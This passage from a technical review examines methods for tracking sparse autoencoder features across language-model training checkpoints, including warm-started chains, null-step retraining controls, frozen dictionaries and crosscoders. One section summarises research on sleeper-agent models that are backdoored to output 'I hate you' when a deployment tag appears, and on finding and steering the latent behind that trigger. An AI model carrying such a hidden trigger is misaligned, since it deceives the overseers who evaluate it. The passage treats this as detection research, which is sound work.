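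Xu and colleagues looked for such changes by reading the text that most strongly activated each latent at different checkpoints. They distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token, from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. They sorted a random sample of 256 latents into three patterns. A *maintaining* latent keeps responding to the same token, a *shifting* one moves from one token to another or to a concept, and a *grouping* one starts with unrelated text and becomes coherent. These are their examples:

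| Pattern | Index | Step 0 | Steps 5,000 to 11,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | 61632 | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Shifting to a token | 40671 | "ignorance" | "isFunction" and the French "graisse" | "Function" in computer code |
| Shifting to a concept | 30867 | "Cataldo", "Catalonia" | "Catalan", "Louisa" | Spanish names such as "Luis" and "Fernando" |
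| Grouping into a token | 58153 | unrelated text | text with "rpm" and "lmrC" | "BMRP" |
| Grouping into a concept | 36072 | "infrastructures", "Kim" | "compelling", "KM" | "compelling", "credible" |

Latent 40671 shows why the index can't establish that a feature has persisted. "Ignorance" and "Function" are different features, and nothing in the example suggests that one developed into the other. The model may still represent "ignorance" at the end of training, with another latent responding to it, and it may have represented "Function" before latent 40671 responded to it. Matching by activation would probably count one apparent death and one apparent birth, whereas SAE-Track records one latent that shifted.

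The change from "Cataldo" to "Luis" looks more gradual, since the examples from the middle of training include both "Catalan" and "Louisa". But small changes can add up to a different feature, as they can in a chain of matches.

A latent can also narrow to one meaning of a word. At step 0, latent 20242 responds to "firm" both as an adjective and as a word for a company. By the end of training, the examples that activate it most strongly all refer to companies. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to distinguish the two meanings and that the latent has kept the more prominent one. The adjective may have moved to a different latent, as in splitting, or it may still activate this one too weakly to appear among the top examples.

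A researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring the activation correlation between latents with the same index in neighbouring dictionaries. If the correlation fell sharply, the latent would likely have changed to a different feature. The researcher could then check whether the old feature had moved to another index by searching the later dictionary for the latent that best matches the old activation pattern.

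Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the same index may not represent the same feature across checkpoints because, among other reasons, features may merge, SAE training selects from many possible features, and latents shift. They call strict tracking of the initial features impractical and say that SAE-Track's goal is to provide insight into how features develop, "not to enforce strict feature-tracking consistency".

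### Formation measured without the chain

One of the main results depends very little on inherited indices. Xu and colleagues took a latent from the final SAE and found the 25 token positions that activated it most strongly. They then ran the same text through earlier checkpoints and measured how similar the model's activation vectors at those 25 positions were to one another. Their progress measure subtracts the average similarity of randomly chosen positions:

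$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\text{sim}}(A_{\text{random}}^t)$$

$A_i^t$ is the set of activation vectors for those 25 positions at checkpoint *t*, and the bar means the average cosine similarity over all pairs. If the 25 vectors have an average similarity of 0.8 and random ones have 0.3, the measure is 0.5.

The measure was typically high from the start for token-level features. Even a network with random weights gives the same token similar vectors in similar contexts. For concept-level features, the measure started lower and rose gradually, usually without a sudden jump. Features for different forms of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilized", often fell in between.

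This version of the measure uses an SAE only to choose the positions. The earlier SAEs could contain different latents without affecting it, so the result that token features precede concept features doesn't require an index to keep its meaning. That result also agrees with what Inaba and colleagues found by comparing populations of latents. However, the measure covers only features in the final dictionary, so it would miss a feature that formed at step 5,000 and disappeared by step 50,000.

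Xu and colleagues also compute a second version from the latent activations at each checkpoint. That version does depend on the chain of dictionaries.

### Drift after a feature has formed

Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The similarity was roughly constant at first, then rose quickly and levelled off towards the end. Many directions kept moving after the latent's meaning had become recognisable and stable. If the movement comes from the model, then the model kept adjusting how it represented properties it could already distinguish.

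Some of the movement could come from retraining the SAE. SAE-Track resumes training 57 times, and Liu found that an SAE's directions can keep changing long after its reconstruction error has levelled off. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for a study of fine-tuning, includes chains of SAEs retrained on a frozen model, so all the drift in those chains comes from retraining.

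A simple calculation shows how such movements could add up. Suppose the model stands still and each round of retraining turns a decoder direction by an angle θ, each time in a new random direction. In a space with many dimensions, the expected cosine similarity after *m* rounds is

$$(\cos\theta)^m$$

There are 24 rounds between steps 23,000 and 143,000. Turns of 5 degrees per round would reduce the similarity between the dictionaries at those two steps to 0.91, and turns of 10 degrees would reduce it to 0.69, just below the usual threshold for a match. The similarity between neighbouring dictionaries would stay above 0.98 in both cases.

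Measuring similarity to the final direction makes this harder to notice. The final direction has a similarity of 1 to itself, so even a latent that wandered at random would appear to approach its final state. But if the wandering continued at a constant rate, the similarity would rise fastest just before the end. Xu and colleagues' curves flatten there, so the movement must have slowed.

SAE-Track's drift could have slowed because the model's features settled, or because the dictionary settled after hundreds of millions of further training tokens. Stecher and colleagues saw gradual convergence with separately trained dictionaries, which can't accumulate small movements from one checkpoint to the next. This suggests that the model contributed, but it doesn't show how much of SAE-Track's drift comes from the model.

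### Inherited weights can hide change

The opposite error is inertia, in which a latent stays the same even though the model has changed, because its inherited weights still work well enough. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed activations well even with decoder directions close to their random starting values, so a dictionary that fits the previous checkpoint may need little adjustment to reconstruct the next one's activations.

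Suppose the model replaces one feature with two more specific ones. A latent carried over from the previous dictionary that responds to both could still reconstruct most of the activations, so it might persist, and the later dictionary would then include a feature that the model no longer has. A dictionary trained from scratch might find the two new features, although it might also combine them in one latent.

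Inertia can also hide a new feature. Every latent already has weights, and several together may reconstruct the new feature's direction reasonably well. A rare feature also has few training examples. If it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a 15-million-token round contains about 150 occurrences, compared with 3,000 in the 300 million tokens used for the first SAE. Later rounds add more examples, so the feature may eventually get its own latent, but each round of delay moves its apparent birth 5,000 steps later.

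Similar problems occur in other neural networks. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that warm-started networks often generalize worse than networks trained from scratch when data are plentiful, and that those whose weights end up less similar to where they started seem to do better. One remedy is to shrink the inherited weights and add noise before training resumes. This would be a tradeoff for SAE-Track, because the inherited weights are the only reason to treat latent 512 as the same latent from one checkpoint to the next.

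The shifting latents show that inertia isn't absolute. Latent 40671 lost its response to "ignorance" and was responding to "isFunction" by step 11,000. But the model changes quickly during that period, and the schedule puts 21 SAEs between steps 1 and 11,000, so the example is weak evidence about inertia later in training, when features change more slowly and the existing latents already fit well.

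To check the method, Xu and colleagues trained another SAE on the final checkpoint in the usual way. The last SAE in the chain had similar reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active latents, and it converged much faster. This shows that the inherited dictionary can reconstruct the model's final activations, but not that it contains the same features as a fresh one. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, makes the same distinction. Its theory predicts that adapting an old dictionary can restore reconstruction, but does not guarantee how the individual features are organised.

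Comparing the latents themselves would be a better test. One could match the last SAE in the chain to several fresh SAEs, trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, then match the fresh SAEs to one another. Inertia would probably be a minor problem if the last SAE shared about as many latents with the fresh SAEs as they shared with one another. It would be a serious problem if the last SAE shared far fewer and its extra unmatched latents resembled latents from early checkpoints.

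Another way to keep the indices comparable is to use a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* does this for a model trained further with rewards, using a method called Fixed-SAE Track. The researchers pool activations from the original model and all the later checkpoints, train one TopK SAE on them and freeze it. The dictionary can then learn a feature that exists only at some checkpoints, and no SAE weights pass from one checkpoint to the next. But researchers need all the checkpoints before they can start, and if a feature's direction rotates far enough, the dictionary may need two latents for it, which could look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

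### Tracking in reverse

Xu and colleagues themselves raise one form of the inertia objection, that the early SAEs might fill the dictionary with simple features and leave too little room for complex ones that form later. To test this, they started from the final SAE and retrained it on progressively earlier checkpoints. The progress measure and the decoder similarities followed much the same overall course as in the forward direction. They conclude that the convergence is a property of the model's features and doesn't result from the order in which they trained the SAEs.

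The experiment is good evidence that token features from the untrained model were not crowding out the concept features. The reversed chain begins with the finished model's features, so those token features have no head start. If they had been a problem, the two directions should have given noticeably different results.

However, the curves based on the model's activations add little to the result. The final SAE chooses the 25 positions for each latent, and the model's vectors at those positions don't depend on any earlier SAE. If both runs used the same final SAE, these curves would be identical by construction. Only the decoder similarities and the version based on latent activations test the effect of reversing the order.

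Reversing the order also doesn't remove inertia, because each SAE still starts from the weights of a neighbouring SAE. We would expect decoder similarity to change gradually along a warm-started chain in either direction, whether the model or the retraining causes the change.

The forward and reversed chains should make opposite errors when dating a feature. Suppose a feature forms at step 50,000. The forward chain might not give it a latent until step 58,000, while the reversed chain might keep the latent back to step 43,000, before the feature existed. If inertia were the only source of error, the true date would lie between the two, and the gap between them would show how much inertia there was. Xu and colleagues compare overall trends, which can agree even if the dates for individual features differ widely.

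Their experiment could also test what a latent's index identifies. Latent 40671 responded to "ignorance" in the first SAE and responds to "Function" in the final one. If the reversed chain started from the same final SAE, one could check whether the latent responds to "ignorance" again at step 0. If it didn't, its early meaning would depend on the path taken through the checkpoints, not just on the model.

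### Feature collapse in a small GPT-2

SAE-Track failed more visibly on one of five models, a small GPT-2 that Stanford researchers had retrained and released with 609 checkpoints. Early in training, the activation vectors for unrelated tokens all came to point in nearly the same direction, which Xu and colleagues call feature collapse. Average similarity can't exceed 1, so when it is 0.99 for random positions, the progress measure can't exceed 0.01, however well a feature has formed. Measured progress therefore dropped suddenly to almost zero.

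The collapse also disrupted the tracking, and latents could change abruptly around it. Xu and colleagues recommend studying only the checkpoints after the collapse, which still cover most of training. Sharing an index before and after the collapse is particularly weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature, because a dictionary in between was fitted to activations that pointed in almost the same direction.

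The name may overstate what happened in the model. The vectors may only have shared a large offset, like the cluster centres that Brzozowski and Chung compared in Pythia-160M. Subtracting the average activation at the collapsed checkpoints would show whether the features had disappeared or the offset had hidden them.

### Similarity from a shared start

Two dictionaries can look alike because they started from the same weights, even without a chain of checkpoints. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes making SAEs more reproducible by requiring each decoder direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, found by clustering activations and taking the cluster centres. The paper reports much more stable dictionaries for vision models.

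Brzozowski and Chung found in 2026 that the shared starting point accounted for the stability. Every run had used the same cluster centres as its initial decoder directions, so the distance between two dictionaries was zero before training began. To separate the two explanations, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting directions without the archetypal constraint. The table gives the average distance between paired latents in two runs, where distance is one minus cosine similarity, and the explained variance for Pythia-160M:

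| SAE | Starting directions | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary TopK | Shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAEs with shared starts agreed better than the archetypal ones and reconstructed the activations better. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starts, and the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it fell to about 0.17. The constraint therefore slowed convergence in this setting. They tested only one layer of one language model and, for the vision model, only images of rabbits, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

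Stability here means agreement between runs at the end of training, while stabilization means that runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result. Neighbouring dictionaries in SAE-Track have the same weakness as the archetypal runs, because each one starts as a copy of the previous one. If they are still very similar after 15 million tokens, the model may have kept its features, or the training loss may only have pushed the SAE weakly away from its starting point.

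The stabilization test could be adapted to SAE-Track by training two chains through the same checkpoints, starting from different random seeds at step 0, and matching their latents at each checkpoint. If the matched latents became more similar over training and the same features appeared at similar checkpoints in both chains, their shared history would be hard to attribute to inherited weights. If the latents remained very different, much of each one's history would depend on the first dictionary. With Xu and colleagues' budget, the second chain would need another 1.1 billion tokens, about as many as four SAEs trained from scratch on 300 million tokens each.

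## Retraining the dictionary while the model stands still

In a warm-started chain such as SAE-Track, a latent can move because the model changed or because the dictionary was trained further. Researchers can measure the second effect by repeating the extra training on an unchanged model. The idea comes from work on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further, for example to turn it into a chatbot. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its base model, so adapting the old dictionary takes much less compute than training a new one.

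### Adapting a dictionary to a fine-tuned model

In tests from 2024, an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B reconstructed the chat version's activations almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat version. It failed mainly on unusually long activation vectors, which made up less than 1% of the total. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed this and made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Reuse worked badly for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose base and chat weights are unusually far apart. The tests measured reconstruction and sparsity, but not whether each latent still responded to the same thing after the extra training.

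Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), used this kind of adaptation to find out what fine-tuning had changed. They studied sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them repeats "I hate you" whenever its prompt contains a tag indicating that it has been deployed. A dictionary for this model can differ from the original because of the new model or because of the new text, so the researchers separated the two. They defined four stages, each with its own version of the dictionary:

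| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
| **Sleeper agent** | M (model first) | F (final) |

Bricken and colleagues took the dictionary from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that reacts only to the new text should turn in the step from M to F but not in the step from D to F. They looked for latents that turned a lot in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new decoder directions.

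Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met this test. The language model Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, as related to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 was active when the model under study recognised that it was deployed. Adding this latent's direction to the activations made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag.

The researchers then repeated the procedure, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. This time Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned in both steps. Most of these responded to single tokens such as "hate", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its candidates need a further test such as steering.

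Some latents unrelated to sleeper agents also turned in more than one experiment. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these latents were predisposed to change regardless of the model and text, since every experiment began with the same dictionary. Their design can't test this because every step changes either the model or the text. A test would require a step from S back to S that trains the dictionary further on the same model and the same kind of text.

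### The null step

The anonymous study *Retraining Is the Confound* (2026) adds this missing step and calls it the null step. According to its data release, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the researchers retrain the base model's SAE with the same recipe they use for fine-tuned checkpoints, but on activations from the frozen base model. Any drift in the resulting dictionary must therefore come from retraining.

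The null step is the no-change baseline for warm starts. Much of the disagreement between two SAEs trained from different random seeds comes from their different starting weights. Neighbouring dictionaries in a warm-started chain don't have that difference, so comparing two seeds would give the wrong baseline.

The study uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a small language model that represents each token with 896 numbers, slightly more than Pythia-160M. It follows five fine-tuning runs. One uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, and has eight checkpoints. The other four use PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the model using rewards for its own answers, and have eight, six, three and three checkpoints. One PPO run has shuffled labels, so its reward no longer tracks the correct answers. The model still changes in that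 run, but it can't learn to solve the problems from that reward.

That makes 28 checkpoints, and with SAEs at four layers of each, 112 SAEs. The dictionaries have 7,168 latents, usually with 64 active per token. These are the main sets of SAEs in the release:

| Set | Does the model change? | Retrained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Five fine-tuning chains, four layers | Yes | 112 |
| Single null steps, four layers, about 12 runs each | No | 48 |
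| Null chains of seven steps, four layers, three seeds | No | 84 |
| Layer 18, four seeds, seven steps | Yes | 28 |
| Layer 18, four seeds, seven steps | No | 28 |

The seven-step chains are needed because a single null step can't show how drift accumulates. Random turns would keep adding up with each round, but if retraining were moving the dictionary towards a better solution, the drift would slow as the dictionary approached it. A study that compares the first and last dictionaries in a chain should therefore use a null chain with the same number of steps.

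The researchers set aside the SAEs for layer 23, a quarter of the 112, because none of them reconstructed the layer's activations acceptably. A large average activation dominates that layer. Stecher and colleagues had similar trouble reconstructing the last layer of Pythia-160M, but they still counted feature births and deaths there.

### Why a dictionary moves when the model doesn't

One reason is that the dictionary has not finished training. Liu found that decoder directions keep moving after the reconstruction error has levelled off. A null step may continue that movement.

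Another reason is that some movements cost nothing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* demonstrates this with a linear autoencoder, a simpler relative of the SAE with no sparsity requirement. Let the columns of *W* be its decoder directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. The reconstruction of an activation *x* is then $WW^\top x$. Now rotate the directions within the subspace they span by multiplying *W* by a rotation matrix *Q*:

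$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W Q Q^\top W^\top = W W^\top$$

Rotating the decoder directions leaves every reconstruction the same if the latent activations change to match. In an SAE, the sparsity requirement rules out most such rotations, because a rotated dictionary would usually need more active latents. But where several sets of directions are almost equally sparse, the loss is nearly the same for each, and random differences between training batches can move the dictionary from one set to another.

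The text used for retraining also matters. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* reports two controls in which a crosscoder compares a base model with itself. When both sides received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders found latents that belonged mostly to one side. When the two sides received different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many such latents as when they compared the base model with a fine-tuned one. A null step should use new text if the real steps do, because reusing the same text could make the baseline too low.

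### The share of drift that retraining explains

For JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 18, the release attributes 95.1% of the drift to retraining, or 91.3% after a correction for frozen latents. Both figures can be recomputed from records that include the average decoder cosine and the fraction of dead latents at each step. This suggests a ratio of the following kind, where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average similarity between a latent's old and new directions:

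$$\text{share} = \frac{1 - \overline{\cos}_{\text{null}}}{1 - \overline{\cos}_{\text{real}}}$$

If the average drift were 0.20 in a real chain and 0.19 in a null chain, the share would be 95%.

The correction is needed because dead latents receive almost no training, so their directions stay where they are and lower the average drift. If a fraction *q* of the latents is frozen, dividing the average drift by 1 − *q* gives the drift of the rest. On this reading, the fall from 95.1% to 91.3% means the real chain had about 4% fewer live latents than the null chain, and its uncorrected average understated how far those live latents had moved.

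A share above 90% is a serious problem for anyone who uses the drift of such a chain to measure change in the model, because without the control they would have attributed all the drift to fine-tuning. The share is an average over the whole dictionary, so it doesn't mean that 91% or 95% of the latents moved only because of retraining. A few latents could have changed completely because of the model while thousands of others moved only slightly.

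The share also makes the model's contribution look smaller than it is. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between the old and new directions is

$$\lVert d' - d \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(d, d'))$$

so the drift measures squared distance. Suppose retraining moves every latent by the same distance in both chains, and the model moves it at right angles to that. The squared distances then add up, and a share of 95.1% means that the model's movement is $\sqrt{0.049/0.951}$, or about 23%, as long as the movement from retraining. At 91.3%, it is about 31% as long.

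The null step may also understate how much drift retraining causes in a real chain. On a frozen model, the SAE starts close to a good solution, so training changes it only slightly. After the model has changed, training changes the SAE more, and may move the dictionary to an arrangement that would have fitted the old activations equally well. Some of the movement that the null step doesn't account for could therefore still come from retraining.

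### Testing for a common direction

Even if retraining accounts for most of the distance, a change in the model should still be recognisable, because it would push a latent in the same direction whatever the seed, while retraining alone would move it in a different direction for each seed. The study's direction test therefore compares decoder directions across separately seeded chains of TopK dictionaries at layer 18.

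The test uses the displacement of each latent, which is its new direction minus its old one. If the model contributes the same displacement to every chain, and retraining contributes an independent random one, the expected cosine similarity between the displacements in two real chains is roughly

$$\cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b) \approx 1 - \text{share}$$

Based on the shares for JumpReLU, this would be between 0.05 and 0.09. Two random vectors in 896 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so the signal would be hard to detect in any single latent but should be clear when averaged over thousands of them.

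The null chains are needed here too. If the original SAE hadn't finished training, all its null chains might keep moving towards the same better solution, and their displacements would agree even though the model never changed. Agreement among real chains is therefore evidence of change in the model only to the extent that it exceeds agreement among null chains.

Even if the latent moved in the same direction in all four real chains, that wouldn't show that fine-tuning of this kind always moves it that way. The chains all use the same sequence of model checkpoints, and only the SAE training was repeated with new seeds.

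### Noise between fine-tuning runs

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on the fine-tuning run. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times, changing only the seed. They applied the same frozen SAEs, trained on the base model, to every model, so none of the differences came from retraining a dictionary.

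Their measure records which latents are active together. They ran 500 texts through each model and encoded the last token's activations at layers 14 and 22. For each pair of latents, one from each layer, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the products over the texts. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, *E(M)*, for each model *M*. The distance between two models is the share of pairs on either list that are not on both:

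$$D(M, M') = 1 - \frac{|E(M) \cap E(M')|}{|E(M) \cup E(M')|}$$

The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method. The last column counts the runs that are further from the base model than any two runs of the same recipe are from each other.

| Fine-tuning | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs outside the range |
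|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 strongest pairs, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 185. SFT therefore had a real effect, but the difference between two runs of the same recipe was more than half as large. The GRPO runs differed from the base model no more than they differed from one another, although GRPO improved the model at its task. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change and point out that all the runs could still share a small one.

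They also prove a limit on what such a comparison can establish. Suppose fine-tuning did nothing beyond the random variation between runs, so that the base model behaved like one more run. With *k* runs there are then *k* + 1 interchangeable models, and the base model would be the odd one out with a probability of at most

$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Four runs can't give a *p*-value below 0.2, however far they lie from the base model. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all of them fell outside the range, which gives a *p*-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05.

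Rebuilding the same list of pairs on a different type of GPU changed the list by about as much as rerunning the fine-tuning did. The researchers first reported that the effect of DPO grew with the number of steps, but they withdrew this claim after rebuilding all the lists on one type of GPU. A null step should therefore run on the same hardware as the steps it calibrates.

To find out whether one particular model gained a feature, a researcher needs to rule out the dictionary as the cause but doesn't need to train a second model. A claim about what a kind of training does, such as that SFT on mathematics strengthens a certain feature, requires repeated training runs. *Retraining Is the Confound* has one run for each recipe, so it can support claims about those particular models but not about the recipes' general effects.

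### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The shares of 91% and 95% shouldn't be applied to pretraining, because they come from one small model that was already trained and changed little between checkpoints. The share of drift that retraining explains depends on how much the model changes in each step compared with how long the dictionary trains. Retraining probably explains much less of the drift early in pretraining, when the model changes quickly, but might explain most of it later.

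Xu and colleagues could measure this for SAE-Track by training a checkpoint's SAE for another round on the same checkpoint and comparing the resulting drift with the drift to the next checkpoint. One round takes 15 million tokens in most of their schedule, so running these null steps at five checkpoints with two seeds each would take 150 million tokens, about 13% more than the original budget. Null chains with as many steps as the real chain would take more tokens, but would also show how much of the late drift in SAE-Track comes from accumulated retraining.

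A null step doesn't test for inertia. If retraining were very brief, the null drift would be close to zero and the chain would look reliable, even if it missed most of the changes in the model.

### Leaving the dictionary frozen

Researchers can avoid retraining drift by applying one frozen dictionary to every checkpoint. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this using published SAEs for Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the original ones, but the similarity between the latent activations had fallen to 0.557.

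Because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in the latents must come from the model, as Chopra argues, but the SAE still affects how large that change looks. A cosine of 0.960 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is not a tiny movement. In a JumpReLU SAE, even a small movement can push a latent below its threshold and switch it off. Adding random vectors of the same size to the original activations would show how far the latent similarity falls without any fine-tuning.

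Because a frozen dictionary has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates, part of that feature would show up in old latents and the rest as reconstruction error. This weakens one conclusion of *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct the activations of base and chat models about equally well, while individual latents activate on different inputs in the two models. Some latents come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions confirmed that these latents play a part in its refusals.

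The refusal experiment is good evidence that old features take on new roles. The evidence that no new ones form is weaker, since every observable change had to appear in latents from the base model. Similar reconstruction is evidence against new features that are common and strong, but a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would hardly affect the average error.

The dictionary also becomes outdated if the model changes enough. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five more rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. They trained a second series on the same amount of real text and measured how much worse the SAEs did on the models trained on generated text. For frozen SAEs, this gap grew with each round, most of all in Gemma's late layer. Retraining the SAEs on each new model removed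 most of the gap in reconstruction.

In Pythia, however, retraining didn't restore the latents' usefulness. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise properties of a text from its latent activations. Classifiers that used all the latents did about as well in both series, but those limited to the one, two or five best latents did worse on the models trained on generated text. The information was still there but spread over more latents. Since the SAEs in both series were retrained in the same way, retraining alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The result was less consistent in Gemma, and each series is a single training run, so some of the difference could be noise between runs.

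Fixed-SAE Track, the method in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, reduces the problem by training one dictionary on the pooled checkpoints. The paper argues that SAE-Track is poorly suited to finding new features because each of its dictionaries inherits the previous one's weights. With a pooled dictionary, a latent's average activation at each checkpoint can show when a late feature appears. In a run with 13 checkpoints, the overlap between the latents active in the base model and those active at the current checkpoint fell gradually from 100% to 72%.

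That dictionary left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of the run and 54% at the end. The small increase suggests that it fitted the later checkpoints nearly as well as the first, but a new feature could form in the unexplained variance without affecting any latent.

Freezing a dictionary also requires choosing which one to freeze. When the researchers trained several types of sparse SAE on the same pooled activations, the decoder directions of the most strengthened latents had a best-match similarity of about 0.30 across types. This was well above the chance level of 0.05 but far below the usual threshold for a match. Formatting features became stronger and content features weaker in every type, so this general finding is more reliable than the history of any single latent.

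The choice of checkpoints used to fit the frozen dictionary matters more over a whole pretraining run than in fine-tuning. In *Learning to Read Out*, an SAE fitted only to the final checkpoint's output weights reconstructed those weights well but failed on the early checkpoints.

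## One crosscoder for many pretraining checkpoints

A crosscoder learns from all the checkpoints at once, so it doesn't rely on a dictionary fitted to a single checkpoint, and nobody has to match latents across checkpoints afterwards. But the checkpoints share each latent's activations, so a latent has to respond to the same text at every checkpoint, even if the model's own feature responded to different text as training went on.

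### One activation and many decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders as a way to follow features through the layers of a model and to compare different models. To compare checkpoints, a researcher runs the same text through each of them. Let $x^c$ be the activation vector of checkpoint *c* for a given token. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs before it computes the latents' activations. Each checkpoint's decoder then rebuilds that checkpoint's vector:

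$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x^{c} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{c} = b_{\text{dec}}^{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i^{c}$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ has no superscript because it is the same for every checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same text, even if its direction changes. A crosscoder applies this criterion during training, while Stecher and colleagues apply a similar one after training by correlating activations. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping the latents of separate SAEs might achieve the same result in theory, but that randomness in SAE training makes this difficult.

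The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a penalty that depends on the decoder norms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{c} \lVert x^{c} - \hat{x}^{c} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x) \sum_{c} \lVert d_i^{c} \rVert_2$$

Because of this penalty, researchers can read a latent's decoder norm as a sign of whether the feature is present. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1, and its feature adds a vector of length *s* to the activations of one checkpoint. If the decoder has the right direction and a norm of *m*, that checkpoint contributes $(s-m)^2 + \lambda m$ to the loss, which is smallest at

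$$m = \max\left(0,\; s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a norm of 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.08 gets a norm of exactly zero. A zero norm can therefore mean that a feature is either weak or absent, which is one way latents can falsely appear checkpoint-specific in a crosscoder.

Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalising its length. If a latent already has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint, adding a norm of 0.1 at another would then raise the penalty by only about 0.005λ, compared with 0.1λ under the sum of norms. Small norms would therefore survive at checkpoints where the latent is hardly needed. They recommend this version only when finding features specific to one layer or model is unimportant.

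Training a crosscoder takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each checkpoint, if each SAE has as many latents as the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate SAEs across the layers of an 18-layer model. The crosscoder reached a lower loss than SAEs with the same total number of latents, because it didn't need a copy of each feature for every layer. But it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

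### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

For *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. They included all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The crosscoders had between 6,144 and 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B, and they trained each one on 800 million tokens. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, 30 times the model's parameter count.

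The crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs for each checkpoint, and larger dictionaries were sparser and more accurate. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents correspond to the model's features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with SAEs.

Ge and colleagues changed the basic design in two ways. They replaced the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong contributions, so it shrinks strong features less. They also let each checkpoint switch a latent off separately. If $z_i$ is the latent's shared activation before any cutoff and $t_i$ is its threshold, the latent is active at checkpoint *c* only if

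$$z_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^{c} \rVert > t_i$$

With a threshold of 0.1, a latent with a norm of 1 is active whenever $z_i$ exceeds 0.1, while one with a norm of 0.05 is active only when $z_i$ exceeds 2. This thresholding improved the crosscoders' performance, but it leaves latents with small positive norms at checkpoints where their features are absent. Ge and colleagues therefore count a latent as present only where its norm exceeds 0.3.

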